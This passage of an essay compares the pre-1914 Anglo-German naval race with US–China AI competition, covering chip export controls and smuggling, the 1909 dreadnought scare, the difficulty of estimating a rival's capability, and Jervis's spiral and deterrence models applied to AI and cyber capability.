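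| Institute for Progress | Chips made in 2026, with unrestricted H200 sales | 1.2 to 6.7 |

Anthropic's figure is plausible by this standard, and may be low for newly made chips. Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, about a third of its total compute. If the 10% in the customs estimate includes all of these chips, the American advantage without them would have been about 11 to 1 instead of 7 to 1. This is a rough calculation from two separate datasets, but the result is close to Anthropic's figure.

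### Yards at home and factories abroad

Britain built its dreadnoughts in British yards, with British guns and mountings. The United States designs the best AI chips and owns most of them, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that a single Taiwanese foundry makes most of the chips in US data centres. The Admiralty could expand the capacity that limited its shipbuilding by talking to two firms over a winter, whereas the US government has to persuade foreign companies, and a new chip factory takes years to build.

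If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, American data centres would keep the chips they already had. But Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the compute in place at the end of any year was added during that year, so even a short interruption would be serious. China would suffer as well. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to semiconductor supply shocks, although this measure covers the whole economy, not just AI.

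The United States can deny its rival the means of building, an option Britain lacked because Germany had its own steel, guns, armour and nickel. Britain was even a supplier to Germany. In January 1908 British naval intelligence heard that Krupp had ordered a 4,000-ton forging press from Davy Brothers of Sheffield. The Admiralty treated the order as a clue to Krupp's capacity, whereas today the export licensing office would deal with it.

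Refusing to sell the press would probably have achieved little, since Krupp was one of the most advanced engineering firms in the world and could have looked for another supplier. A refusal works much better when there is only one supplier, as there is for extreme ultraviolet lithography. Even then, the United States needs its allies' help. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* describes how the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep chipmaking machines from China. Britain's lead in shipbuilding never depended on a foreign government's consent in this way.

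### Do export controls slow China down?

The best evidence that Huawei's chips are not an adequate substitute for American ones is the trouble Chinese companies take to get American chips. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. In 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a mismatch that Epoch AI considers consistent with smuggling. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in data centres in Southeast Asia.

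Chinese executives have complained about the shortage too. Anthropic quotes one, at a large cloud company, who called the effect of supplying the restricted chips "huge, really huge". Anthropic chose quotes that support its case, but eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) also reports that people in the Chinese industry played down expectations that their industry would soon overtake America's.

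This evidence shows that the controls hurt China but can be evaded. If a third of China's compute is smuggled, the controls have been much less effective than they appear from legal sales figures. American Action Forum reports that Washington has more recently extended the controls to remote computing services, which would cover the Southeast Asian route if Washington can enforce them.

Critics of the controls argue that they push China to build up its own industry, and some evidence supports this too. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. The food delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is plausible. China is also making more of its own memory.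 Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

The controls' role in causing this progress is harder to show. Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, as Anthropic points out, and would presumably have continued them anyway. Anthropic does not mention that the same history suggests China would lag somewhat even without controls. The controls more plausibly help Huawei by sending it customers. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. Developers who cannot get them have to make the Chinese software work, and their fixes make Huawei's next chip easier to use.

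For about the next two years, the slowing effect looks much larger. Even as China makes more memory, Epoch AI expects Nvidia to get nine times as much computing power as Huawei from each gigabyte by 2028. Since Nvidia would also have 11 times as much memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much total computing power. Huawei hopes to improve its chips by stacking their circuits vertically, but the first such chip is not due until 2030.

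American policy could change the balance sooner than Huawei can. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* estimates that selling China the maximum of 890,000 H200s would raise the country's total processing power by more than 250% over the level projected for 2026. Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January.

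## Misjudging what a rival can build

In March 1909 the British government told Parliament that Germany might have 17 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers by April 1912. Germany had ten in the spring of 1912. The Admiralty had good intelligence about German contracts and factories, but it misjudged how quickly Germany would build the ships.

### From Krupp's workshops to a forecast

In May 1906 H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, told the Admiralty that Krupp was greatly enlarging its plant at Essen. He said the new machinery could only be meant to make more heavy guns and mountings. Mulliner's firm stood to gain if the navy believed him, and a senior officer noted that he wanted confirmation from "an unprejudiced source".

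Mulliner became notorious in August 1909, when his account in The Times caused a political storm. But Seligmann finds that he had given the Admiralty little new information. It had known about the expansion since 1905, and Philip Dumas, the naval attaché in Berlin, saw building work at Essen in 1906 and 1907. In July 1908 the director of naval intelligence, Captain Slade, concluded that Germany would soon be able to lay down eight or nine battleships a year and finish them in two and a half to three years.

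This caused no alarm at first. McKenna, the navy minister, later told the Commons that the Admiralty had known about Krupp's expansion in the winter of 1907 to 1908. According to Hansard (1909), he said Germany had needed the expansion to carry out the 1908 Navy Law, and nothing had suggested that Germany would build ahead of the law's dates.

In October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned two battleships that it was not supposed to order until April 1909. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed the story. The Admiralty wanted a second source and turned to Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who worked for the arms firm Vickers. In early 1909 the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let Dawson in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. He saw that work had begun on the keel of a large battleship, weeks before the official contract date.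 Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of the year, about as much as all the main British arms firms together used in a full year.

The Admiralty inferred that ships begun early would be finished early. McKenna gave the Commons the resulting count on 16 March (Hansard, 1909). Germany had five ships under construction from its earlier programmes and four from 1908, and firms were already collecting material for four more from the 1909 programme. He expected Germany to have all 13 during 1911. The law provided for another four in 1910. McKenna said Germany would have 17 ships by April 1912 if it hurried those too, or by that autumn without further acceleration.

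Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, went further. He assumed that both countries could build a ship in two years and that Germany had in effect laid down eight in 1908. If it laid down eight more in 1909, it would have 21 by 1 April 1912, against 20 for Britain. If it then started another four on 1 April 1910, it would have 25. McKenna objected that German yards could not build that many.

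| Forecast | What Germany would have to do | German ships by April 1912 |
|---|---|---|
| Usual assumption before the scare | Keep to its published programme | 13 at most |
| McKenna | Also hurry the four ships of 1910 | 17 |
| Balfour | Lay down eight in 1909 and build each in two years | 21 |
| Balfour's extreme case | Start four more on 1 April 1910 | 25 |
| Outcome, by Seligmann's count | | 10 |

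The actual number is nine, excluding the battleship Oldenburg, which joined the fleet only in May. Even the estimate from before the scare was too high. Tirpitz made the best forecast, but the Admiralty was less inclined to believe him than anyone else. He told the Reichstag that Germany would have only 13 in the autumn of 1912, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Spectator (1909) called the government's figures "so confused and so tentative" that it declined to discuss them.

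### The step that failed

At the end of March Tirpitz admitted that the navy had promised two contracts early, for the Oldenburg and the battlecruiser Goeben. He said the aim was to get a better price, and that the navy still expected delivery 36 months after the official contract date of 1 April 1909. So the Admiralty was right about the contracts. David Lloyd George, the chancellor, had dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip", and some historians have suspected the Admiralty of exploiting a scare to get more money. Seligmann makes a good case that it was sincere. Its internal intelligence reports still treated the early contracts as fact in January 1913, long after the budget fight was over. The prime minister had also given McKenna his job because he wanted someone sceptical of naval spending, yet McKenna risked his career over the extra ships.

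The Admiralty assumed that Germany, having placed early contracts for two ships, might be doing the same for all four in the 1909 programme. Its more serious mistake was to assume that ships started early would be finished early. Neither the Oldenburg nor the Goeben entered service early, because German yards were slow and armour usually came late.

British informants saw the plant and the hulls but not the delays. A party of Argentine officers told the Admiralty in 1909 that Germany had at least 12 battleships under construction. The number was high partly because the ships were being built slowly, but it sounded like a huge output.

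The Admiralty had heard an innocent explanation for the early starts. By his own later account, Dumas told Admiral Fisher in August 1908 that the Germans were starting ships slightly early to keep men employed during a slump. Ten days after that meeting, Fisher passed on a very similar report to McKenna. When Tirpitz gave much the same reason for the early work at Schichau, British officials did not believe that starting early left the completion dates unchanged.

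They had grounds for suspicion. Tirpitz had always denied ordering ships ahead of the published schedule, and the Germans kept the attaché out of the most important yard. Fisher wrote that Britain needed "a large margin against lying". Having too few ships was also a worse mistake than having too many. An unnecessary battleship wasted money, but if Britain discovered a shortage in 1911, it could not make it up by 1912.

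Seligmann's view that the officials were probably just being prudent seems too generous. Slade wrote in his diary that he was certain Germany meant to lay down eight ships by the end of the following year. Prudence can justify building for the worst case even when officials doubt the forecast, so it doesn't explain his certainty.

The four contingent ships turned out to be unnecessary for 1912. Without them, Britain still planned to have 16 by the end of 1911, compared with Germany's ten. The four ships did widen Britain's lead in 1914, which was 29 to 17. Without them, it would have been 25 to 17 if later programmes had stayed the same.

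### Grey's proposal to exchange information

On 29 March the foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, proposed a way to prevent such scares. The two admiralties would tell each other, perhaps through their naval attachés, what they were spending and how far along their ships were (Hansard, *Vote of Censure*). At the time, a statement from the German navy passed through the German foreign ministry, the ambassador in London and Grey before it reached the Admiralty. Grey thought no message sent this way would settle doubts about the speed of shipbuilding.

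Germany had just assured Grey that it would not accelerate its programme and would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912. It also said that the two ships with early contracts would not be ready for trials before April 1912. Grey accepted these assurances as an honest statement of intention and told the House that they disposed of the idea that Germany was preparing to have 13 in 1910.

But he listed what the statement left out. Germany allowed six months for trials, so in an emergency it could use a ship half a year before the official date. It had given no details of the designs. It could also stockpile turrets and gun mountings without ordering any ships, then build quickly if its intentions changed. Arthur Lee, who moved the censure motion for the opposition, argued that intentions were worthless for planning because they could become "obsolete in a week", while a battleship took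 two years to build.

Grey's exchange would have shown Britain how slowly work on the Oldenburg was going, through regular reports backed by visits to the yard. It would not have uncovered a store of gun mountings at Essen unless the attachés could inspect factories too, and Britain could not have learned from it what Germany would do in 1911.

Germany had less to gain from the arrangement than it might seem. Sharing information about its ships would have made it easier for Britain to keep ahead at the lowest cost. Sharing was also unpopular in Germany. According to the Papers Past report, a newspaper linked to the German Navy League called it a "regrettable weakness" even to have told Britain that Germany would not speed up. But Grey warned that a lack of information could itself be a reason to build. If Germany was building slowly and kept this secret, Britain would assume it was building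 fast.

A year later, in March 1910, the Admiralty could give Parliament the official German completion dates but still could not confirm or contradict them, according to Hansard (1910). The two governments kept discussing an exchange of information, but none was operating when war broke out.

### American estimates of Chinese AI

DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington in January 2025, this time because people had underestimated a rival. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, writes that neither the American nor the Chinese government knew much about what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous. Graylin has spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and he argues for narrower export controls. Still, his remark about Beijing suggests that spying on the Chinese government would not have helped much.

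Graylin does not discuss the naval race, but both errors involved estimating how efficiently a rival used its resources, which was the hardest thing to observe from outside. In 1909 the British judged Germany by its factories and expected more ships than it could deliver. Anyone who judged Chinese AI by its chip supply before 2025 would have expected weaker models than DeepSeek produced.

R1 also tempted people into the opposite mistake, of concluding that the American lead was over.

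Estimates of the present lead vary widely. Graylin, writing around spring 2026, says that people once put the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at 12 to 14 months, but that it has shrunk to two or three. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 18 months for Mythos measures something different, because that model was unusually strong in one area. Each figure also suits its source's argument.

Part of Graylin's evidence is that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year of 2026 came within a few per cent of the best American ones. This gap is hard to convert into months because the answer depends on how fast scores are rising. A model four points behind the best score on a test is two months behind if that score is rising by two points a month, but eight months behind if it is rising by half a point a month. Graylin also points out that four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter,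 a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese in April 2026. But he says the new Chinese models cost about a tenth as much as their American rivals, so their popularity may be due more to price than to quality.

A single figure for the gap also hides differences between kinds of AI. Graylin reports that Chinese video generators from Kuaishou and ByteDance significantly outperform those from OpenAI and Google. If so, the United States was already behind China in video generation.

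### Which forecasts can be scored?

Few estimates of Chinese AI are precise enough to check, and some of those cannot be checked yet. Anthropic's estimate of 6 to 18 months, counted from the spring of 2026, gives a range from this autumn to the autumn of 2027. Graylin cites benchmarks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos at cybersecurity within weeks. This suggests that Anthropic's advantage was short-lived, but OpenAI is an American company, so it does not show when a Chinese one will catch up. Epoch AI's forecast of Huawei's output in 2026 will be easier to check, once the year's production figures are in.

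Large Chinese orders for H200 chips were reported in January, but Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that China had bought none by the spring. The Chinese government had required companies to get its approval before buying.

This does not make the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's calculation wrong, because it described what would happen if the sales went ahead. Treating it as a forecast would have been a mistake, as it was with Balfour's figure of 25 ships. In both cases the rival's government chose to do less than it could, though Beijing may change its mind.

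### Models that nobody outside can see

Dawson could count hulls from the ice, but outsiders can't observe a trained model that way because it is a file on a company's computers. They usually learn what it can do only after its release, which developers can delay for months.

Release dates show how far one company is behind another only if both hold back their finished models for the same length of time. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese company finishes an equally good one in July and releases it in August. The Chinese company is six months behind, but the release dates are only three months apart. If it had also waited four months, until November, they would have been six months apart.

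A comparison of publicly available models can miss an important model, such as Mythos, which Anthropic had announced but not released to the general public when Graylin wrote.

People inside a company tend to make a different error. They overestimate their lead because they know their own unreleased models but see only what a competitor has published. Their competitor may be doing the same.

Americans can probably judge Chinese models better than the Chinese can judge American ones. Many Chinese companies release open-weight models and detailed papers on how they made them. An American laboratory can run such a model on its own machines and test it for as long as it likes. Chinese researchers can send questions to the leading American models but cannot examine their parameters. To guess what is coming next, they may have to rely on the size of American data centres and spending plans, much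 as the Admiralty had to judge what Germany could build from Krupp's new workshops.

Foreign observers could easily overestimate what the American government can use. Graylin says that approving a model for the most sensitive military work can take over a year. He mentions reports that the United States planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that was then 20 months old. An observer who assumed that the American military had the latest models would have been wrong by well over a year.

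### Rivals who were not racing

Sometimes a rival is not trying to build the weapon at all. In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield gives the American atomic bomb project as an example. The physicist Leo Szilard pressed for a bomb because he feared that Germany would get one first. Hitler decided against a full programme in June 1942, six months before the first chain reaction in Chicago, but the Americans carried on.

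The defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg spent the late 1950s working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1961 at the latest. In 1961 a new estimate put the number at four, while the United States had about forty. The earlier forecast was too high by a factor of about a hundred, whereas the British forecast in the naval scare was too high by 70%, and Germany had at least been building ships.

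Belfield fears that people who worry about AI will support a crash programme because they wrongly believe that China has one. The warning is reasonable, but two well-chosen stories cannot show how often such mistakes happen. A commenter made this objection, and Belfield agreed that the post was not meant to prove a general pattern. The post also mentions an error in the other direction, when American officials thought the Soviet Union would need ten years to build an atomic bomb and it took four. Belfield also suggests that the dreadnought programme may be a case of accurate intelligence. The intelligence about the contracts in 1908 was accurate, but the forecasts that the Admiralty based on them were not.

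### When better information calms a race

In the winter of 1908, accurate but incomplete information made the naval race worse. London correctly learned that Germany had placed contracts for ships early, but not that German yards would take more than three years to finish them. The Admiralty would have had much less reason to worry if it had also known the building time, and there might have been no scare that year if it hadn't heard about the contracts at all.

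More information does not always calm a race, and formal models of technology races also allow for this. A leader may slow down on learning that its rival is far behind, but has a reason to hurry if the rival is only two months behind. The weaker side may also react badly to having its weakness exposed. In October 1961 an American official revealed in a speech that the United States knew there was no missile gap. Belfield thinks this humiliated the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and counts the largest nuclear test in history, nine days later, as part of the response. That seems doubtful, since Khrushchev had announced the test before the speech, but the humiliation may well have made relations worse.

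Reassuring news can also come too late. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, after learning in late 1944 that there was no German bomb to deter. No other scientist left for that reason. The United States did not slow its missile programme after 1961 either. By then both programmes had staff, budgets and political support that no longer depended on the original fear.

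To tell whether a rival has begun a crash programme in AI, Belfield suggests watching its computing power and government spending, and checking whether its leading researchers have stopped publishing. These signs could give early warning, but they are all evidence of effort. In 1909 the British had plenty of evidence of German effort and still overestimated the result. Tests of finished models are a better guide to what a rival can do, though they come later and miss anything the rival has not released.

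## Was the race driven by fear or by ambition?

The Admiralty could not have learned why Germany wanted its ships just by counting them, however accurately. If Germany was building out of fear of Britain, a British offer to slow down might have eased the race. If it was building to extract concessions, the same offer would have encouraged it to continue. Political scientists have a model for each possibility, and much of the argument over American and Chinese AI policy depends on which one applies.

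### The spiral and deterrence models

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, set out the spiral and deterrence models in his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes based on the book, presents each model as an explanation of how a policy meant to improve a rival's behaviour makes it worse.

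In the spiral model, both states would accept the status quo, but each fears the other. One arms or makes threats, expecting its rival to become more careful. Instead, the rival gets frightened or angry and hardens its position. The first state decides it was too mild and applies more pressure, and a minor quarrel grows into a confrontation.

In the deterrence model, one state wants more than it admits. When its rival makes a concession to satisfy it, the first state concludes that threats work and demands more. If the rival finally refuses, the first state may not believe the refusal and may go far enough to start a war.

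| | If the rival is afraid | If the rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | It relaxes | It demands more and doubts later warnings |
| Stand firm | It arms further | It backs down or settles for less |

Choosing the wrong policy can be disastrous. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, gives the example of British leaders in the 1930s. They treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of their views about what had caused the First World War. Jervis thinks France may have made the opposite mistake in the 1920s, when it kept a large army and reacted quickly to any German assertiveness.

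Sometimes firmness and conciliation will both work, and sometimes neither will. According to the MIT notes, firmness is safest against an aggressor that knows it is one, because such a state takes any concession as a sign of weakness. A state that doesn't see itself as an aggressor will think the firmness unprovoked, so conciliation may be safer. The lecturer's example is the Kaiser's Germany, which on this account forgot each act of aggression as soon as it had committed it. The content of a concession also matters, because some concessions add to the rival's power and let it take things it could not have taken before.

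### When one state's safety threatens another

In his 1978 article on the security dilemma, Jervis asks when states that want only safety can get it without alarming each other. He argues that this depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether anyone can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

The advantage depends partly on cost. If one country adds ten guns and its neighbour can restore its safety with five, the first country then needs only two or three more, and the build-up soon stops. If the neighbour needed twenty, each reply would be bigger than the last. The advantage also depends on whether a country does better by striking first, which affects how dangerous a crisis is once the weapons exist. Jervis combines his two conditions into four possible worlds.

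| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons for attack and defence look alike | The most dangerous world, in which states that want only safety behave like aggressors | Arming still alarms others, but all may be fairly safe |
| Weapons for attack and defence look different | Aggression is possible, but there is some warning | The safest world |

Jervis thinks Europe before 1914 came close to the most dangerous of the worlds he describes because its leaders believed that attack would win quickly, a belief that trench warfare later disproved. He argues that if they had understood their own weapons, they would have been living in the safest one.

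This applies to armies better than to fleets. Mines, submarines and coastal forts protected ships in harbour, so neither navy had much reason to strike first, and both began the war by preparing to defend themselves. But Jervis finds navies particularly hard to classify as offensive or defensive, and geography made the problem worse. Grey told King Edward VII that the German army could conquer Britain if the German fleet ever became superior, but that no British naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this view half correct. A fleet that could protect Britain's imports could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade, so no ratio of battleships would have made both countries feel secure.

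### The case for fear

Germany had reasons to worry about British sea power. In January 1896 the German Emperor sent the Kruger telegram, congratulating the president of the Transvaal, in southern Africa, on defeating a raid from British territory. The British public was furious. The historian David Stevenson, in his introduction to the pre-1914 part of *Arms Races in International Politics*, traces Germany's Navy Laws to the humiliation Germans felt over the telegram. Even Eyre Crowe, a British Foreign Office official and harsh critic of Germany, recorded in his *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany* (1907) that the German government had prepared to protect its fleet from a British attack.

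During the Boer War, which began in 1899, Britain claimed the right to stop neutral merchant ships and search them for contraband. Britain gave way when Germany protested, but the German Emperor told his people that a stronger fleet would have allowed a firmer response. A state acting out of fear could also have concluded that it needed a stronger fleet. Crowe himself thought it natural for a country supreme at sea to inspire "universal jealousy and fear".

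After 1908, British and German suspicions fed each other. In 1914-1918-online, Bönker describes German fears of an imminent British attack and British fears of secret German shipbuilding. The 1909 scare, in which Britain ordered eight ships after Germany awarded two contracts early, fits the spiral model well.

This can happen even if everyone is rational. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) uses a formal model of an arms race to show that a build-up should make even an unbiased observer more afraid, because the observer does not know the builder's aims and aggressive states have more reason to build.

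The spiral reading explains the years after 1908 better than the start of the race. For most of the first decade, Britain worried about France and Russia, and Germany's programme went ahead anyway.

### The case for ambition

Under Tirpitz's risk theory, the fleet was meant to make Britain offer concessions. Stevenson also sees it as primarily a tool of political leverage and secondarily a means of fighting, and notes that Germany did not admit the fleet's anti-British purpose.

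Tirpitz also held that Germany should refuse to negotiate until the fleet was complete. This is odd if his main concern was safety, since an agreement could have reduced the danger sooner and more cheaply. Successive chancellors did want an agreement, but Bönker finds that Tirpitz had an effective veto and used it to wreck their efforts. Germany's leaders therefore had at least two sets of motives.

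The order of events partly supports the deterrence model. Germany sped up its shipbuilding while Britain was ordering few ships, and slowed down after Britain stood firm in 1909. In the winter of 1911 to 1912, Berlin shifted its priority from the navy to the army. Stevenson reports that the German army got its first substantial increase in manpower for two decades, while the number of capital ships laid down fell from four a year to two.

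But the 1908 law had set the rate of four a year for only four years, so some of the fall was already scheduled. Germany also had urgent reasons to spend more on its army. Stevenson attributes the land arms race largely to Russia's recovery from its defeat by Japan and to a series of crises in the Mediterranean and the Balkans. British building made further German battleships a poor investment, but it is hard to know how far Germany would have turned back to the army if Russia had stayed weak. Germany also introduced another navy bill in 1912, so it had not simply given up.

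Tirpitz's plan assumed that a threatened country would give in, when it is more likely to resist and look for allies. States often make this mistake, which the MIT lecturer lists among the causes of spirals. An ambitious state can therefore start a spiral without wanting one.

Historians dispute how much the German challenge mattered to Britain. Bönker's account doesn't settle the question, and Seligmann's work supports parts of both positions. He thinks the alarm of 1909 was sincere, but Britain was also doing more than reacting to each German law. According to Stevenson's summary of a later chapter, Seligmann finds that Britain won partly by broadening the contest to include combat readiness and many kinds of technology as well as numbers of ships.

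On this evidence, German ambition started the race and fear on both sides made it larger. Skold also treats the race as lopsided, with Britain trying to keep its dominant position and Germany trying to take it. The pure spiral model, in which both states would have accepted the status quo, does not fit Germany under Tirpitz.

### Crowe's case for ignoring motives

Crowe offered two explanations of German behaviour and thought Britain could decide what to do without settling which was right. Germany might be deliberately seeking supremacy in Europe and at sea, or it might have no clear plan and be pushing for trade, influence and colonies wherever it could.

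He saw a flaw in the first explanation. A country secretly planning to overthrow Britain should have taken care to stay friendly until it was ready, but Germany had kept picking quarrels. Still, he concluded that there was "no actual necessity" to choose between the explanations. An unplanned expansion could turn into a planned one at any time, and a dominant Germany would be just as dangerous to Britain whether or not it had planned its rise.

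Crowe recommended a less aggressive policy than his reputation suggests. He thought Britain should not oppose peaceful German expansion or tell Germany how many ships to build, since dictating would only make Germany persevere. Instead, Britain should lay down two ships for every German one, to convince Berlin that the race was hopeless. It should also be courteous but stop making concessions without getting something in return. Crowe compared Germany to a blackmailer who comes back for more after each payment. He cited Britain's refusal to yield to France in the 1898 dispute over Fashoda, on the upper Nile, after which relations between the two countries later improved.

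Whether Britain could ignore German motives depends on how much harm misjudging them would do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that yielding does Britain 10 units of harm if Germany is expansionist and 1 if it is merely afraid. Standing firm does 2 units of harm against an expansionist Germany and 5 against a frightened one, because it provokes more building. If p is the probability that Germany is expansionist, the expected harm is 1 + 9p from yielding and 5 − 3p from standing firm, so standing firm is better whenever p is above one third. Britain could then act without being sure of German motives, but it would still need a rough estimate of p. Crowe's stronger claim holds only if standing firm does less harm than yielding even against a frightened rival, and he gave little attention to that case.

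A German official could have made Crowe's argument about Britain. Whatever the British intended, their fleet could destroy German trade, and a hostile government might replace a friendly one in London. If both sides follow this reasoning, both build warships, and each takes the other's ships as proof that it was right.

Grey called the memorandum "most valuable" and had it sent to the prime minister and other senior ministers. A colleague who signed himself "F." was less sure that motives could be left out. He compared the Emperor to "a cat in a cupboard" who might jump out anywhere, and thought different men in charge would transform the situation.

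### Arming more than safety requires

A state can be sincerely afraid and still build the wrong weapons. Glaser (2004) argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a state should arm if a build-up is the best way to protect itself and its other vital interests, even at some risk of provoking a war. On this account, a race is dangerous when a state arms although its situation does not call for it, because the build-up reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely.

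By this test the German battle fleet was probably a mistake, even if the fear behind it was real, because Britain could afford to outbuild it. Jervis argues that strong land defences could have made Germany secure. He also blames Germany's desire for an unreasonably high level of security, which amounted to a wish to escape its geography.

Britain depended on imported food, which makes its fleet easier to justify than the four extra dreadnoughts of 1909. The case for those four ships rests on what officials knew at the time.

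### American and Chinese motives

Like Crowe's argument about Germany, much of the American case for staying ahead in AI depends little on what the rival wants. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, the American commentator Charles Ferguson (2026) argues that AI and drones are shifting military power towards China. He thinks treaties cannot prevent this, since every country would have to comply and software is easy to conceal. His evidence is mostly about capacity. Chinese manufacturers may make 8 to 15 million drones this year, whereas the Pentagon plans to raise production of military drones to 300,000 by 2027. These figures are as poor a guide to China's aims as the capacity of Krupp's workshops was to Germany's.

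*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives a different argument for keeping the lead, based on AI's usefulness rather than on danger. It then considers the country that is behind. If AI improves gradually, that country loses little by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, it has a much stronger reason to sabotage the leader before that happens.

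This is the main reason the spiral model might apply to AI. When the White House announces that it wants "global AI dominance", officials in Beijing have to consider that it may be serious. An American who says that the winner will gain irreversible power is also telling China that it must not lose. China may then speed up, which American officials can cite as proof that they were right to hurry. This can happen even if a decisive lead is impossible, as long as both governments think one might be possible.

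The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology and doubts that it is one. He thinks Chinese laboratories would probably follow soon after an American breakthrough, as the Soviet Union did with the bomb, so an American lead would matter only if it were decisive at once. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the piece, replies that coming first mattered a great deal in the Second World War and much less in the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends partly on which of those conflicts the present rivalry resembles.

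Wang also gives an example of how easily Americans can misread Chinese aims. People in San Francisco tell him that Beijing wants Taiwan for its chip factories, although Beijing has wanted the island for about seventy years.

China's statements of purpose support either reading. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which can sound like a bid for supremacy. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI, which can sound like reassurance. But Tirpitz did not announce his real purpose, and China's statements may not reveal its purpose either, because a country that is behind has reasons to make both statements whatever it intends.

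### What would count as evidence

Behaviour is more informative, especially when it requires a sacrifice. According to *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, states that want only security can, under some conditions, reduce others' fears by not building arms. If China passed up a military use of AI that it could easily afford, or accepted inspections that applied to both sides, that would be evidence that it was driven by fear. If each American concession led to a new Chinese demand, particularly on an unrelated matter such as Taiwan, that would support the deterrence model. So would a refusal to discuss limits until China had caught up, which was Tirpitz's policy for Germany.

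High spending is much weaker evidence of ambition. Jervis warns that a state with more arms than it seems to need may just be insecure, and may reduce them if other states are conciliatory.

The same tests apply to the United States, which already has several times as much compute as China. If fear is the motive, American leaders should feel safe enough at some margin to stop trying to widen the gap. If no margin is enough, they either have another motive or want more security than anyone can have.

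The closest thing to an experiment so far is the US decision in January 2026 to permit some sales of the H200 chip. This was the kind of concession the MIT lecturer warns about, because the chips would have made China stronger. Under the deterrence model, China should have taken them and pressed for better ones, but by the spring it had reportedly bought none. That looks more like fear of depending on an American supplier, although a government planning a long contest would also want its own chip industry. American pressure also cannot explain the whole Chinese effort, since China's main chip programmes are older than the export controls.

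### Can anyone tell offensive AI from defensive AI?

Cyber capability is a useful test because AI has improved at it so quickly. Pruet and colleagues use it as their example of "spiky" AI, meaning AI that is extraordinarily capable in a narrow area. A model that finds flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder break in. The work is nearly identical until someone decides how to use the result, so inspecting the model would not reveal its purpose.

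Even a purely defensive country would want a model that can attack, both to test its own networks and to learn what its rivals might be able to do. Jervis describes the same problem with submarines in the 1970s. He classes missile submarines as defensive because they were suited to retaliation, and he classes the means of hunting them as offensive. But a state that only wanted to protect its submarines still had to study how to hunt them.

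Good defences can also worry other countries, because they can make it safer to attack. Jervis notes that Egypt could attack Israel in 1973 only because Egyptian air defences covered the battlefield. Similarly, a country that had secured its own networks with AI could attack other countries' networks with less fear of retaliation.

It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders will gain more. An attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to find and fix many, though the defender starts with the source code and may have a better model. The balance may differ between a software company that issues fixes within days and a power station running twenty-year-old equipment. Pruet and colleagues list AI's effect on the balance between offence and defence among the remaining uncertainties. If attackers turn out to have the advantage, AI in this area will resemble the most dangerous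 of Jervis's four worlds.

Governments' use of software flaws is easier to classify as offensive or defensive than the AI models that find them. Jervis argues that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. A secret store of unrepaired flaws depends entirely on surprise, since each flaw becomes useless once the software's owner learns about it and fixes it. A government that reports a flaw gives up its own chance to exploit it, so reporting is fairly good evidence of defensive aims. But other countries can count only the flaws it reports, not the ones it keeps.

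## Richardson's arms race equations and how they fit the evidence

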